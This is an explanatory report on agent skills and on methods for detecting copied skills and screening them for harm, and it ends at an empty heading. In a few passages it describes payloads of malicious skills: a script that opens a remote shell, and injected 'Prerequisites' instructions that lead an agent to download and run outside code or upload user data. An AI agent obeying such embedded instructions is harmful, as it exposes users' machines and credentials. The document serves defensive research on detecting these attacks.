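# Clone detection and risk screening of agent skills

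## What is an agent skill, and how does it reach an agent?

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, often with small programs, that an AI agent loads to carry out a particular kind of task, such as filling in a PDF form or reviewing code. The agent is a language model that can act on a computer by reading and writing files, running commands and calling online services. Claude Code, Codex and the open-source OpenClaw are all agents of this kind that accept skills. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and released it as an open standard on 18 December of that year. Anyone can write a skill or install one from a marketplace, a public site that hosts skills or lists skills hosted elsewhere.

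Clone detection is the search for skills copied from other skills, and risk screening is the search for skills that could harm whoever installs them. Researchers study the two together because a copy of a harmful skill does the same damage under a new name, and scanners (programs that check skills for signs of harm) mostly examine one folder at a time. Clone detection could lead an investigator from one confirmed harmful skill to its copies.

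### The folder and its main file

The rules of the format fit on one web page, Agent Skills' *Specification*. A skill needs a single file, SKILL.md. The folder around it may also hold `scripts/` for programs, `references/` for longer documentation and `assets/` for templates, images and data. Here is the SKILL.md of an invented, harmless skill, whose folder also contains a short Python program:

```
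---
name: word-count
description: Counts the words in a text file. Use when the user
  asks how long a document is.
---

If the user has not named a file, ask which one they mean.
Leave out the bibliography unless the user wants it counted.
Then run this command and report the total:

    python scripts/count.py FILE
```

The lines between the two rows of hyphens are the metadata. Only the name and description are required. The name can have up to 64 characters and must match the folder's name. The description can have up to 1,024 characters and should cover what the skill does and when to use it. Optional fields hold a licence, the software the skill needs, a list of tools the agent may use without asking (still experimental) and any other labels the author adds. The rest of the file is prose followed by code, in this example three sentences of instructions and one command. The format doesn't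 restrict the prose or the code.

Most skills have all three kinds of content. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found code in SKILL.md in 78% of skills, and practically every skill has prose. Separate script files are rarer. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found them in 11.8% to 15.7% of the skills collected from GitHub and two marketplaces, but in 44.1% of those from a third marketplace, ClawHub. A tool that inspects only script files would therefore miss much of the code that agents run.

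### From description to running code

An agent loads a skill in three stages. First, at startup, it places the name and description of every installed skill in its system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. This takes about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. Second, if the user types "how long is my thesis?", the model matches the request to the description of the word-count skill and reads all of its SKILL.md. Third, it opens other files or runs scripts as the instructions require.

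The middle stage is a judgement by the model, and no compiler checks it, as *GitSkills* (2026) points out. A skill has no effect until the agent picks it and follows it. *Skill Roulette* (2026) cites a survey in which 26.4% of skills sampled from GitHub had no routing description, the text an agent uses to decide when a skill applies. A harmful skill can therefore sit unused for a long time, so its author has the same reason as any other to write a good description.

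Scripts raise a different problem because the model may run code it has never read. In Anthropic's example, a skill for PDF files includes a Python program that extracts the fields of a form, and Claude can run the program without loading its text. This saves tokens and gives repeatable results.

That code usually runs with the user's own permissions. Help Net Security's *SkillSpector* (2026), a profile of a scanner from the chip company NVIDIA, lists what a skill's script can reach: the command line, the environment variables (where programs often keep passwords for online services) and the SSH directory, which holds keys for logging in to other machines. A skill can also expose data without a script, if the agent obeys a sentence such as "upload the user's notes to this address". What the script or the written instructions can do depends on the program around the model. Xiong and Zhang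 (2026), in *After the Party*, note that this host program decides which tools the agent sees and where they may run, so the same text can do more on one computer than on another.

### Hosting and listing

ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw, hosts skills that authors upload as folders. Each upload gets a version number, and the site keeps the earlier versions, according to OpenClaw's documentation page *ClawHub*. Xiong and Zhang counted 68,096 listings there on 14 July 2026. The number had almost doubled between March and late June, from 33,399 to 65,175, although the creation of new listings peaked in March and had dropped to a fraction of that by May.

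The marketplace skills.sh, run by the web company Vercel, is an index of skills kept in outside repositories (project folders on a code-hosting site, nearly always GitHub). According to Vercel's *About skills.sh*, the site ranks skills by how often people install them and shows each one's source repository. To install a skill, the user types a command with the name of a GitHub account and repository. The front page, Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory*, gives an undated count of 1,522,971 skills. SkillsDirectory also points to outside repositories, but it moderates submissions. Holzbauer and colleagues put its size at 36,109 skills on 9 March 2026, when skills.sh had 86,800.

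Researchers have also studied two larger collections of skills. Zhu and colleagues used a snapshot of SkillsMP, another marketplace, with over two million listings. *GitSkills* found 1,877,981 distinct SKILL.md texts on GitHub.

These numbers can't be added together, because the same GitHub folder may appear on several sites. Holzbauer and colleagues downloaded 296,389 skills from GitHub and the three marketplaces, and had 238,180 left after removing identical ones. Some listings are also out of date. The team could not retrieve 21,800 skills because their folders were no longer in the repositories the marketplaces linked to. The count labeled "All Time" on the front page of skills.sh probably includes many such missing skills.

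Listing a skill also creates a security risk when the marketplace does not control the files. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned repositories that an outsider could take over while marketplaces still sent users there. These repositories supplied 121 skills, one of which had more than 1,000 recorded installs. ClawHub avoids this weakness by keeping its own copy of the files.

Skills can also reach an agent without a marketplace. On 24 November 2026 Anthropic announced that servers using the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside services, can supply skills to Claude directly. Shopify, HubSpot and Atlassian already do this, according to Diario TI's *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias*. Users install nothing separately, and the skills change whenever the company updates its server. Diario TI adds that the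 announcement gave no detail on how anyone reviews the skills.

### Copies in place of dependencies

Programmers normally reuse each other's work by reference. A JavaScript project that needs a date-handling package from npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, lists the package's name and version number in a file. When the package's author fixes a bug, the project can get the fix by updating. Anyone who finds a flaw in the package can look up which projects depend on it.

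The skill specification has no field for a skill's source or for other skills it builds on, and a version number can appear only among the free-form labels. Zhu and colleagues describe how people duplicate a skill's file, rename it, translate the instructions or replace a code block, and publish the result as a new skill. The copy keeps any flaw in the original, and repairing the original later does not fix the copy.

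Some sources have partial records of a skill's origin or history. ClawHub keeps version histories. GitHub saves every change to a file, and *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) uses those records to reconstruct how skills developed, but the history doesn't carry over when somebody pastes a file into another repository. NVIDIA signs the skills it publishes and attaches a card listing their owner and dependencies, but this helps only with NVIDIA's skills. Names are also of little use for tracing skills. *Skill Roulette* cites a finding that 46.3% of the listings in one marketplace shared a name with another listing.

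Researchers therefore have to infer copying from the content. They call a skill a clone of another when the two are so similar in metadata, prose or code that copying is likely, although similarity alone cannot prove it. Many clones are made for legitimate reasons. *@skills* (2026) documents that the payments company Stripe publishes the same six skills once for each brand of agent, and that some repositories exist to re-host other people's skills in bulk.

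### Harmful, vulnerable or merely powerful

A harmful skill is one built to do damage. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a test collection of such skills, separates two main ways of delivering the payload, the part that does the damage. In code injection, the payload is in a script or code block. One skill, math-calculator, contained a script that connected to an attacker's computer and gave it a command line on the victim's machine. The lines were nearly identical to those in an older malicious Python package. In prompt injection, the payload is text that misdirects the agent. A skill named google-workspace had a "Prerequisites" section with instructions to download a program from an outside address and run it.

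A vulnerable skill is one whose author meant no harm but made a careless mistake, such as leaving a password in the file. Holzbauer and colleagues found about a dozen credentials in public skills that still worked, so any reader could have used them at the owner's expense.

Some skills are powerful for a good reason. A skill that publishes a website has to read an access token and send it over the network to the hosting company. A malicious skill can read the same token and send it somewhere else, and the two may differ only in the address. Xiong and Zhang searched 64,324 readable ClawHub skills for twelve kinds of sensitive capability, including network access, running commands and handling credentials, and 85.06% matched at least one. Their patterns were broad (a web address could be enough), so the figure measures how common these features are and doesn't estimate danger. *Beyond Maliciousness*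 (2026), a study of 6,309 listings from ClawHub and SkillsMP, likewise profiles what a skill exposes separately from whether it is malicious.

Researchers differ on which skills should be flagged. Xiong and Zhang told their human reviewers to flag any definite concern worth a person's attention, but not to flag a skill for sensitive capability alone. Their rule covers carelessness as well as malice. Guo and colleagues counted only malicious skills, and they included harmful skills they had generated themselves only if the damage happened when an agent ran them. Flagging a skill for a password left in by mistake would be correct under the first rule but a false alarm under the second.

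### Scoring a detector

The standard measures all come from counting four outcomes. Suppose a scanner checks 1,000 skills, of which 20 are harmful (the counts are invented):

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| No alarm | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

- Recall is the share of harmful skills that the scanner flags: 18 of 20, or 90%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are correct: 18 of 67, or 27%.
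- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless skills that the scanner flags: 49 of 980, or 5%.
- The base rate is the share of all the skills that really are harmful: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), which comes to 0.41 here. It stays close to the lower of the two.

Some studies instead report Macro-F1, the average of the F1 score for spotting harmful skills and the F1 score for spotting harmless ones (0.97 in the example). The same scanner would have a Macro-F1 of 0.69. For a clone detector, recall and precision are defined the same way, but over pairs of skills rather than single skills.

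Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If r is recall, f the false-positive rate and b the base rate, precision equals rb / (rb + f(1 − b)). For the same scanner, with r at 90% and f at 5%, precision rises from 27% to 95% on a collection that is half harmful. Test collections often have about that proportion; *MalSkillBench*, for example, has 3,944 harmful skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Harmful skills make up a smaller share of marketplaces. Even the audit that exposed ClawHavoc, a malware campaign on ClawHub, found only 341 harmful skills among 2,857, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026). At that base rate of 12%, the scanner's precision would be 71%.

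It also depends on what counts as a correct alarm. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) describe running NVIDIA's scanner, without its optional language-model check, over the 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files that their small company used or might install. They read all 276 serious alarms they counted, and none pointed to a harmful skill. Three concerned settings that the company keeps broad on purpose, and four concerned two old skills that carelessly told the agent to read a credentials file directly. The other 269 were mistakes, some of them set off by skills that quoted an attack to tell the agent to ignore it. The scan's precision was therefore zero for harmful skills, 1.4% if careless skills also count, and 2.5% if every accurate description of a risky feature counts.

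## How can a program tell that one skill is a copy of another?

The fastest test is whether two files are identical. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters, and two different files practically never give the same string. A program can hash every SKILL.md in a collection once, then sort the strings to find groups of identical files without comparing any two files directly. *GitSkills* groups its files this way, examines one file from each group in detail and records where the other copies are.

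### Why one changed line defeats a hash

Any edit to a file gives it a completely different hash. *SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 216,938 skills. A language model wrote about half of them from research papers and technical documents, and the rest came from GitHub and ClawHub. The collected skills included 41 copies of Anthropic's skill for PowerPoint files, spread over 35 repositories. Below the metadata header, all 41 files were identical byte for byte. The headers differed because publishers had renamed the skill ("ck:pptx", "anthropic-office-pptx"), changed its licence, translated its description or replaced "Claude" with "Codex". Each file therefore had its own hash, and a search for identical files would have treated them as 41 unrelated skills.

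One fix is to clean the text before hashing it. Hashing only the part below the header would have matched all 41 copies. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a safety benchmark that draws on public skills, cleaned each SKILL.md before hashing it to find skills that appeared on two marketplaces. Together with filters for very short and non-English files, this step cut 224,270 skills to 175,891. But cleaning removes only the differences people anticipated, and one new word in the body still changes the hash.

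Some exact matches are also weak evidence of copying. Sha and colleagues found files whose entire text was "Follow the instructions in ./workflow.md", a placeholder that a framework writes automatically. Two otherwise unrelated skills can both contain that sentence.

Fuzzy hashes such as ssdeep are an earlier way to detect copies with small edits. They hash a file piece by piece, so a local change alters only part of the result. In *Per-Component Skill Identity*, Liu, Wu and Li (2026) of the security company Palo Alto Networks tested fuzzy hashes on skills with one heavily rewritten component. The AUC, the chance that a true copy scores higher than an unrelated skill, was between 0.53 and 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing. Fuzzy hashes need long runs of unchanged text, and heavy rewriting leaves few.

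### MinHash: counting shared pieces

MinHash estimates how much two texts overlap, so a small edit lowers the score only a little. It starts by cutting each text into short overlapping sequences. The phrases "count words" and "count works" each have seven sequences of five characters. They share five, and there are nine distinct sequences in all. The Jaccard similarity is the number of shared sequences divided by the number of distinct ones, here 5/9 or 0.56.

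Storing and comparing every sequence of every skill would be slow, so MinHash estimates the ratio from a short list of numbers per skill. It uses a set of hash functions, each of which puts the sequences in a different random order. For each order, the program keeps only the sequence that comes first in each text. Here are four orders for the nine sequences (the ranks are invented, and an underscore stands for a space):

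| Sequence | Phrase | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `count` | both | 4 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| `ount_` | both | 7 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| `unt_w` | both | 1 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| `nt_wo` | both | 9 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| `t_wor` | both | 3 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| `_word` | "count words" | 2 | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| `words` | "count words" | 8 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| `_work` | "count works" | 5 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| `works` | "count works" | 6 | 2 | 7 | 1 |

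In order 1, both phrases have `unt_w` first, so they agree. In order 2, "count words" has `_word` first and "count works" has `works`, so they disagree. They agree on `count` in order 3 and disagree in order 4. They agree in two of the four orders, so the estimated similarity is 0.50, while the true value is 0.56.

The estimate works because each of the nine sequences is equally likely to come first overall, and the phrases give the same result exactly when that first sequence is one of the five they share. The chance of a match in any one order is therefore 5/9, which is the Jaccard similarity. Sha and colleagues used 128 orders, which reduces the typical error to about 0.04. To avoid comparing every pair of skills, their program splits each skill's 128 results into bands and compares only skills that match on a whole band.

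They cut the texts into sequences of five words (others use characters) and counted two skills as near-duplicates if their estimated Jaccard similarity was at least 0.8. This caught a copy of Anthropic's theme-factory skill with one added header line containing an identification number. The extra line changed the file's hash but left the similarity at about 0.98. The method missed another copy that kept the names of the ten colour themes but paraphrased every sentence around them, because the similarity fell below 0.8.

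MinHash can also match skills when neither was copied from the other. Sha and colleagues' own software wrote a small helper skill for each of many journal papers, to extract the paper's figures and data links. One of these papers was about whether people with type 2 diabetes take their medication, and another was about when marine turtles nest. Their helper skills had a MinHash score of 0.85 because the software had filled in the same template, keeping the headings and script and changing only details such as the title, date and DOI. Two versions of a skill called fast-io, which differed only in version number and date, scored 0.83, so any cutoff that accepts the fast-io pair also accepts the two helper skills.

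### TF-IDF: giving weight to rare words

TF-IDF, a standard method from text search, reduces the influence of words that appear in many skills. The weight of a word in a skill is its count in that skill, often on a logarithmic scale, multiplied by log(N/n), where N is the number of skills in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Each skill becomes a list of weights, one for every word in the vocabulary. The program compares two lists by their cosine similarity. It multiplies the weights word by word, adds up the products, and divides by the vector lengths of both lists. The result is 0 if the skills share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions.

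Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 skills, and "file" appears in 500 of them, "PDF" in 50, and "invoice" and "contract" in 5 each. With base-10 logarithms, the weights are 0.30, 1.30, 2.30 and 2.30. One skill contains "file", "PDF" and "invoice", and another contains "file", "PDF" and "contract". The sum of products is 0.30² + 1.30² = 1.78 and the squared length of each list is 7.07, so the cosine is 1.78 / 7.07 = 0.25. Jaccard similarity over the same words would be 0.50, because it gives "file" the same weight as "invoice".

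*Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) measured TF-IDF similarity among skills that are not copies, by comparing the descriptions of all 13,203 pairs of skills in one library for researchers. The median cosine between a skill and its closest neighbour was 0.15, and the ninetieth percentile was 0.26. The most similar pairs included two chemistry toolkits and two plotting libraries, which overlap because they do related work.

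TF-IDF still relies on shared words, so a thorough paraphrase or a translation can defeat it.

### Embeddings: comparing meaning

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Its developers train it to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, so "send the bill" and "email the invoice" can get similar lists even though they share no important words. Cosine similarity again measures how close two lists are.

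Liu and colleagues compute separate embeddings for a skill's prose, code and tool declarations, and compress each to 320 bits with a technique called SimHash. Each bit records which side of a random plane the embedding lies on. If the angle between two embeddings is θ degrees, the expected share of matching bits is 1 − θ/180. Even unrelated skills had an average cosine of 0.54, which corresponds to a matching share of 0.68. The team calls two skills near-copies when a weighted average over the three components reaches 0.85.

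To test this, they had a language model rewrite five skills in ten ways each, including paraphrased instructions, code translated into other programming languages, and a full rewrite of prose and code together. The fingerprint matched 49 or 50 of the 50 rewrites to their originals, depending on the run. TF-IDF, at a threshold strict enough to avoid any false match, matched 45 and missed the five full rewrites. This is weak evidence that the fingerprint is better in general, because the team checked it against only ten pairs of unrelated skills, compared with 1,210 for TF-IDF, and didn't test whether the rewritten skills still worked.

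Embeddings worked much worse for Sha and colleagues. They ran seven models over their library and flagged every skill whose cosine similarity to another skill was at least 0.9. This flagged between 49% and 93% of the library, depending on the model. When they read the most similar pairs, they found different skills on related topics, so they reported only their MinHash results.

The size of the collection may explain part of this disagreement. Liu and colleagues also compared 502 skills by independent authors and flagged 11 of 125,678 pairs, all of which were real reuse. At the same rate, each skill in a library of 216,938 would match about 19 others on average, so a rule that looks very precise on a few hundred skills can be hard to use on a marketplace.

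One remedy is to have a language model review the candidates. NVIDIA's *Tier 2* describes how SkillEvaluator, the company's program for testing skills, does this for repeated text within a single skill. SkillEvaluator cuts the skill's files into chunks, such as sections under a heading, and embeds each one. It links any two chunks with a cosine similarity of 0.80 or more, and all chunks connected by links form a cluster. If A matches B and B matches C, all three are in the same cluster even if A and C score below 0.80. A language model then classifies the text in each cluster as a duplicate, a summary of a more detailed version elsewhere, or related but distinct. SkillEvaluator reports only the duplicates.

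To compare one skill with another, however, SkillEvaluator computes only an embedding cosine, without the clustering or the language model. By default, it embeds only the skills' names and descriptions. It labels a pair an exact duplicate at 0.95, highly similar at 0.90 and similar at 0.75. It could therefore miss a copy with a new description, or label two independent skills exact duplicates because their descriptions are nearly the same. An option extends the comparison to the whole of SKILL.md, but not to supporting files. The cutoffs are the same for every embedding model, although Sha and colleagues' results suggest that 0.90 means something quite different from one model to the next.

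### Four types of clone

Researchers who study copied program code have long sorted clones into four types by how much has changed. Zhu and colleagues adapted the scale to skills, where the change may be in the metadata, the prose, the code or any mixture of them. They illustrate it with pairs from GitHub:

| Type | What the copy changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Almost nothing in any part | Anthropic's `docx` and the copy that davila7 publishes as `docx-official` |
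| II | Labels in the metadata or names in the code, with the structure intact | `slack-gif-creator`, published by ComposioHQ and again by davepoon |
| III | Parts of the metadata, prose or code, with the main workflow intact | ComposioHQ's `xlsx` and danielmiessler's `Xlsx` |
| IV | Most of the wording or code, with the same purpose | zebbern's skill for IDOR testing and Dokhacgiakhoa's version of it |

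Type IV clones are the hardest to define and to detect. They have the same purpose but different wording, which is also true of two code-review skills written independently. Zhu and colleagues exclude pairs that only share a topic.

### SkillReuse, step by step

Zhu and colleagues built a detector that compares the metadata, prose and code of two skills separately before deciding whether one is a copy of the other. They first posted it in March 2026 as SkillClone, then renamed it SkillReuse in the version for ASE, a software engineering conference in October.

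1. It splits each SKILL.md into three channels: metadata, prose and code blocks. It drops files with fewer than five meaningful words.
2. It computes TF-IDF weights within each channel. For code, it first splits names such as `countWords` into their parts, keeps some operators and notes the programming language. Then it applies singular value decomposition (SVD), which replaces the thousands of word weights with 256 numbers. Words that tend to occur in the same skills end up contributing to the same numbers, so two texts can match without using identical words.
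3. It takes the cosine similarity in each channel, which gives three scores: m for metadata, p for prose and c for code.
4. It multiplies the scores in pairs, giving m × p, m × c and p × c.
5. It adds a flat-text score, the ordinary TF-IDF cosine of the two whole files, and a structure score. The structure score compares eight properties, such as the number of words, the number of code blocks and the length of the description. Each property runs from 0 to 1, and the score is 1 minus the average difference.
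6. It feeds these eight scores into a logistic regression. This multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a number z, and converts z to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Zhu and colleagues fitted the eight weights and the constant on pairs with known answers.
7. If the probability is high enough to call the pair a clone, a fixed rule assigns the type from m, p and c.

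The IDOR pair shows why the channels matter. IDOR (insecure direct object reference) is a flaw that lets a user open other people's records by changing an identifier in a web request. The original skill had 26 code blocks, about half of the file. Dokhacgiakhoa moved the code into 24 separate files and replaced the prose with links to them, but kept the description and the line "author: zebbern". The similarities are m = 0.95, p = 0.60 and c = 0.00.

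A simple average of these scores would be an unremarkable 0.52. SkillReuse also uses the product m × p, which is 0.57 here, while the two products that involve code are zero. A positive weight on m × p means that strong metadata similarity and moderate prose similarity together count for more than the sum of their separate contributions. The remaining inputs are the flat-text and structure scores.

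In this design, c is zero both when one skill has no code and when both skills have code with nothing in common, a limit that Zhu and colleagues don't dwell on. All three code-related inputs are the same in these two cases, so only the flat-text and structure scores can tell them apart.

The rule for types does distinguish the two cases. It goes through four tests in order and stops at the first that succeeds:

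- Type I if every channel that both skills have scores at least 0.90.
- Type II if the highest and lowest of those channels differ by no more than 0.20.
- Type IV if prose scores at least 0.50 and code scores below 0.50 or is missing.
- Type III in every other case.

The IDOR pair's lowest-scoring shared channel is prose, at 0.60, so the pair is not Type I. Its metadata and prose scores differ by 0.35, so it is not Type II either. It is Type IV because its prose score is above 0.50 and one of the skills has no code.

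This label is uncertain because the code in the IDOR pair moved to other files, which SkillReuse doesn't open. The Type II test is also loose. A pair with similarities of 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45 would pass it, even though about half of every channel differs, which is more than relabelling. Zhu and colleagues took the 0.90 from earlier work on code and set the 0.20 and 0.50 by judgement. They treat the types as descriptions, and none of their detection results depends on the types.

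### How accurate is SkillReuse?

Zhu and colleagues tested the detector on 300 pairs of skills, half of them clones. They took 75 of the clones from GitHub forks, which GitHub records as copies of other repositories. They made the other 75 by altering real skills, for example by renaming variables, deleting sections, removing everything but the headings, or having a language model rewrite the text. The 150 non-clones consist of 50 pairs from different categories and 100 harder pairs from the same category, such as two skills for managing Kubernetes servers.

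| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall on Type IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinHash | 0.962 | 0.673 | 0.792 | 19% |
| Code channel only | 0.802 | 0.673 | 0.732 | 40% |
| Prose channel only | 0.814 | 0.847 | 0.830 | 60% |
| TF-IDF on the whole file | 0.897 | 0.867 | 0.881 | 67% |
| SkillReuse | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.939 | 81% |

SkillReuse found 139 of the 150 clones with 7 false alarms, and TF-IDF found 130 with 15 false alarms. Nearly all the difference in recall comes from Type IV, where SkillReuse found 46 of 57 clones and TF-IDF found 38. On the other three types, SkillReuse found every clone and TF-IDF missed one. MinHash had the highest precision but missed a third of the clones.

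The F1 of 0.939 somewhat overstates SkillReuse's performance, because the team chose each method's best threshold on the same 300 pairs used for scoring. In five-fold cross-validation, SkillReuse's F1 averaged 0.920. On an extended benchmark of 450 pairs, its F1 fell to 0.886, against 0.850 for the best competing method. Recall on Type IV fell to about 75%. SkillReuse's lead over plain TF-IDF is probably about four points, rather than the six in the table.

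The choice of non-clones matters more. For the harder non-clone pairs, Zhu and colleagues picked skills from the same category with a similarity between 0.15 and 0.45. This range excludes the pairs most likely to fool a detector, which are very similar skills that were not copied, like the diabetes and turtle skills. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence of how SkillReuse would treat two skills from one template.

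The team also removed groups of inputs one at a time and refitted the model. Without the channel scores and their products, F1 drops by 6.1 points to 0.878, which is no better than plain TF-IDF. Without the structure score it drops by 4.9 points, and without the flat-text score by 3.2. Removing only the metadata channel or only the code channel lowers F1 by about one point.

It's surprising that the structure score matters so much more than the code, since it mostly measures a file's size and layout and ignores its subject. The benchmark may partly explain this. Forks usually keep the size and layout of the original, as do several of the artificial edits, while a random pair of skills would match only by chance. Skills built from a common template would also match, so the structure score could wrongly flag them as copies.

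To run the detector at marketplace scale, Zhu and colleagues had to handle about 9.4 billion pairs among 137,470 skills. They first discarded pairs whose prose had a cosine similarity below 0.10, which left about 5 billion to score in full. This filter misses 2 of the 150 benchmark clones. They then accepted only pairs with a clone probability of at least 0.80, where precision on the benchmark is about 98%. But half of the benchmark pairs are clones, a far higher share than in a marketplace, so precision in a marketplace could be considerably lower.

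Several comparisons are missing. Zhu and colleagues didn't test neural code-clone detectors, such as DeepSim and MAGNET, because these accept only code and would ignore the metadata and prose, which make up 78% of skill content by volume. They didn't test text embeddings either, although Liu and colleagues' experiment suggests that embeddings do best on the full rewrites that are hardest for SkillReuse to detect. Liu and colleagues didn't run SkillReuse. They object that its SVD and weights are fitted to one collection, so two marketplaces could compare results only if they shared the same fitted model.

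### Scripts and linked files

SkillReuse also doesn't check anything outside SKILL.md, including bundled scripts, so somebody could copy a skill's Python program, write new instructions around it and avoid detection. *SkillTrace* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares whole folders using three kinds of evidence. It measures shared words and shared code by Jaccard similarity. It also uses a language model to turn each skill into a graph of what the agent does: what triggers the skill, the order of the steps, and the tools and files each step uses. The program can then compare graphs without calling the model again. If somebody rewrites every line of a skill that fills in PDF forms, the copy might still inspect the form, extract the fields and check the result in the same order.

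The threshold for each kind of evidence is the score that 95% of pairs stay below when different people independently wrote the two skills to do the same job. This addresses the main weakness of Type IV detection, because the program tests whether two skills are more alike than their shared purpose would explain. It flags a pair if any one of the three scores reaches its threshold.

On 820 copied pairs and 751 controls, SkillTrace had an F1 of 0.898, against 0.783 for a method that measures the similarity of whole folders. Skills that a language model had fully rewritten were among the hardest cases. SkillTrace caught 78% of them, while word overlap across the whole folder caught 32%. Accepting any one kind of evidence increases false positives, from 5% of the independent pairs for each threshold alone to 10% for all the thresholds together.

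Nearly all of the success on full rewrites comes from the graphs, which alone caught 73%, compared with 31% for words and 24% for code. But when Chen and colleagues scanned 36,446 public skills, they didn't use the graphs to flag pairs, because unrelated skills of a common kind, such as wrappers for online services, tend to have similar graphs. The scan was therefore much weaker at catching rewritten skills than their full method was on the benchmark. They also didn't compare their method with SkillReuse, so it's unclear which does better on copies that differ only within SKILL.md.

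### Which skill is the original?

A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it can't show which skill is the copy, however accurate the detector is. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) infers the direction from GitHub's change histories. It dates a skill in a repository to the first recorded change that contains it, or to the repository's creation if that is later, because a copied repository can carry older history with it. If a single change adds ten or more skills, and one earlier repository already held at least half of the added skills that existed before the change, the paper counts that repository as the source.

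Seddik could check this for 1,534 folders, using records left by the programs that had installed the skills. The reconstructed date was within seven days of the recorded one in 94.6% of cases, and the recorded source had held the skill earlier in 99.1%. The rule picked that source in only 26.7% of cases. It favours the repository with the most of the copied skills, usually a large catalogue of other people's work. The dates are therefore good evidence of which copy came first, but the repository the rule picks is often a distributor, not the author.

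## How much of the public skill supply is copied?

The most detailed estimate comes from Zhu and colleagues, who ran SkillReuse over part of the SkillsMP marketplace. They crawled 196,134 listings, about a tenth of the two million they report for the whole site. They could download only 155,547 of these because owners had deleted the other repositories or made them private. After dropping files with almost no text, they had 137,470 skills.

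| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact duplicates | 20,016 (14.6%) |
| Skills with at least one clone | 91,792 (66.8%) |
| Clone pairs | 1,059,923 |
| Clone pairs with two different authors | 1,010,480 (95.3%) |
| Estimated distinct concepts | 56,043 |

The first row counts files identical to another file, excluding one original per group. The other rows depend on SkillReuse, with a pair counting as clones if its estimated probability was at least 0.80. To estimate the number of concepts, Zhu and colleagues built a clone graph, which links every pair of skills that SkillReuse judged to be clones. Skills connected by a chain of links count as one concept, and a skill with no links is its own concept. By this estimate, the marketplace lists each concept 2.45 times on average, and 81,427 of the 137,470 entries are redundant.

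Some of the redundancy comes from aggregators, accounts that collect other people's skills and republish them, often under new names. The ten most prolific of the 14,873 authors supplied 24.7% of the skills. Excluding the largest account lowers the share of skills with a clone from 66.8% to 61.5%, and the inflation from 2.45 to 2.27. Excluding the ten largest lowers them to 56.1% and 2.10, so aggregators explain only a modest part of the redundancy.

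Tiny placeholder files don't explain it either. Only 40.3% of files below 500 bytes have a clone, compared with 73.6% of files between 5 and 30 KB and 84.5% of files above 30 KB. People may copy long skills more often, but long skills may also score higher without any copying, because SkillReuse mostly compares vocabulary and long texts share more ordinary words. Zhu and colleagues report the pattern without interpreting it.

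They also estimated how often a more complete version of a skill exists. They grouped 54,270 skills by name into 8,405 families of at least three members, and measured each skill's length, number of code blocks and amount of prose instruction. They counted a skill as superseded if another member of its family was at least equal on all three measures and higher on at least one, which was true of 67% of the skills.

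That figure is a weak measure of quality, because a copy can supersede the original by adding one useless code block. It also partly follows from the definition. Longer files tend to have more code and more prose, so in any group of files with different lengths, the longest will supersede most of the others. The highest possible figure for these families is 85%, because each family must have at least one member that nothing supersedes.

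### The cost of comparing every pair

A collection of N skills contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the collection roughly quadruples the number of pairs to compare. The census had 9.4 billion pairs, and the 1,877,981 distinct texts in *GitSkills* would make about 1.8 trillion.

Zhu and colleagues' prose filter passed 53% of the census pairs, about 5 billion, to the full detector. This nearly halves the detector's work, but the filter still has to check every pair. MinHash with bands avoids most comparisons but misses most rewritten copies.

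On the benchmark, the filter discarded only 1.3% of the true clones, but with so few pairs the actual loss rate could be nearly 5%. The filter uses only prose, so the clones it misses probably include copies with translated instructions. For example, if someone translated a skill's English instructions into Chinese and kept all of its Python, the filter could discard the pair before SkillReuse compared the code.

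### How many of the links are false?

The share of skills with a clone falls from 89.0% at a probability cutoff of 0.60 to 66.8% at 0.80. Zhu and colleagues chose 0.80, the strictest cutoff they tried, and call the result a conservative lower bound. It is a lower bound only if nearly all the links at 0.80 are correct, which their benchmark can't establish.

The benchmark precision of about 98% at that cutoff means about two false alarms among 150 non-clones. The same error rate across 5 billion pairs would produce 67 million false links, more than 60 times the number of links SkillReuse reported. The real rate must be far lower, which makes sense because most of the benchmark's non-clones are deliberately difficult pairs from the same category.

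How much lower is unknown. The 1.06 million links are 0.02% of the pairs scored, so a false positive rate of 0.01% would produce about 500,000 false links, roughly half of those reported. A rate of 0.0001% would produce only about 5,000. A detector that made no mistakes on 150 non-clones could still have a false positive rate of 2%. To rule out a rate of 0.01%, it would need to make no mistakes on about 30,000 non-clones. Reading a few hundred of the reported links would be an easier check, but Zhu and colleagues don't describe doing this.

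Exact duplicates can confirm only part of the 66.8% clone rate. Since 20,016 files are redundant, at most 40,032 skills (29%) can have an identical copy. The rest, at least 38% of all skills, count as clones only because SkillReuse classifies them that way.

The share of links between skills by different authors is more stable, changing from 95.3% to 96.5% when the cutoff is 0.60. But two skills picked at random usually have different authors too, so false links would also produce a high share.

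### Chains that merge unlike skills

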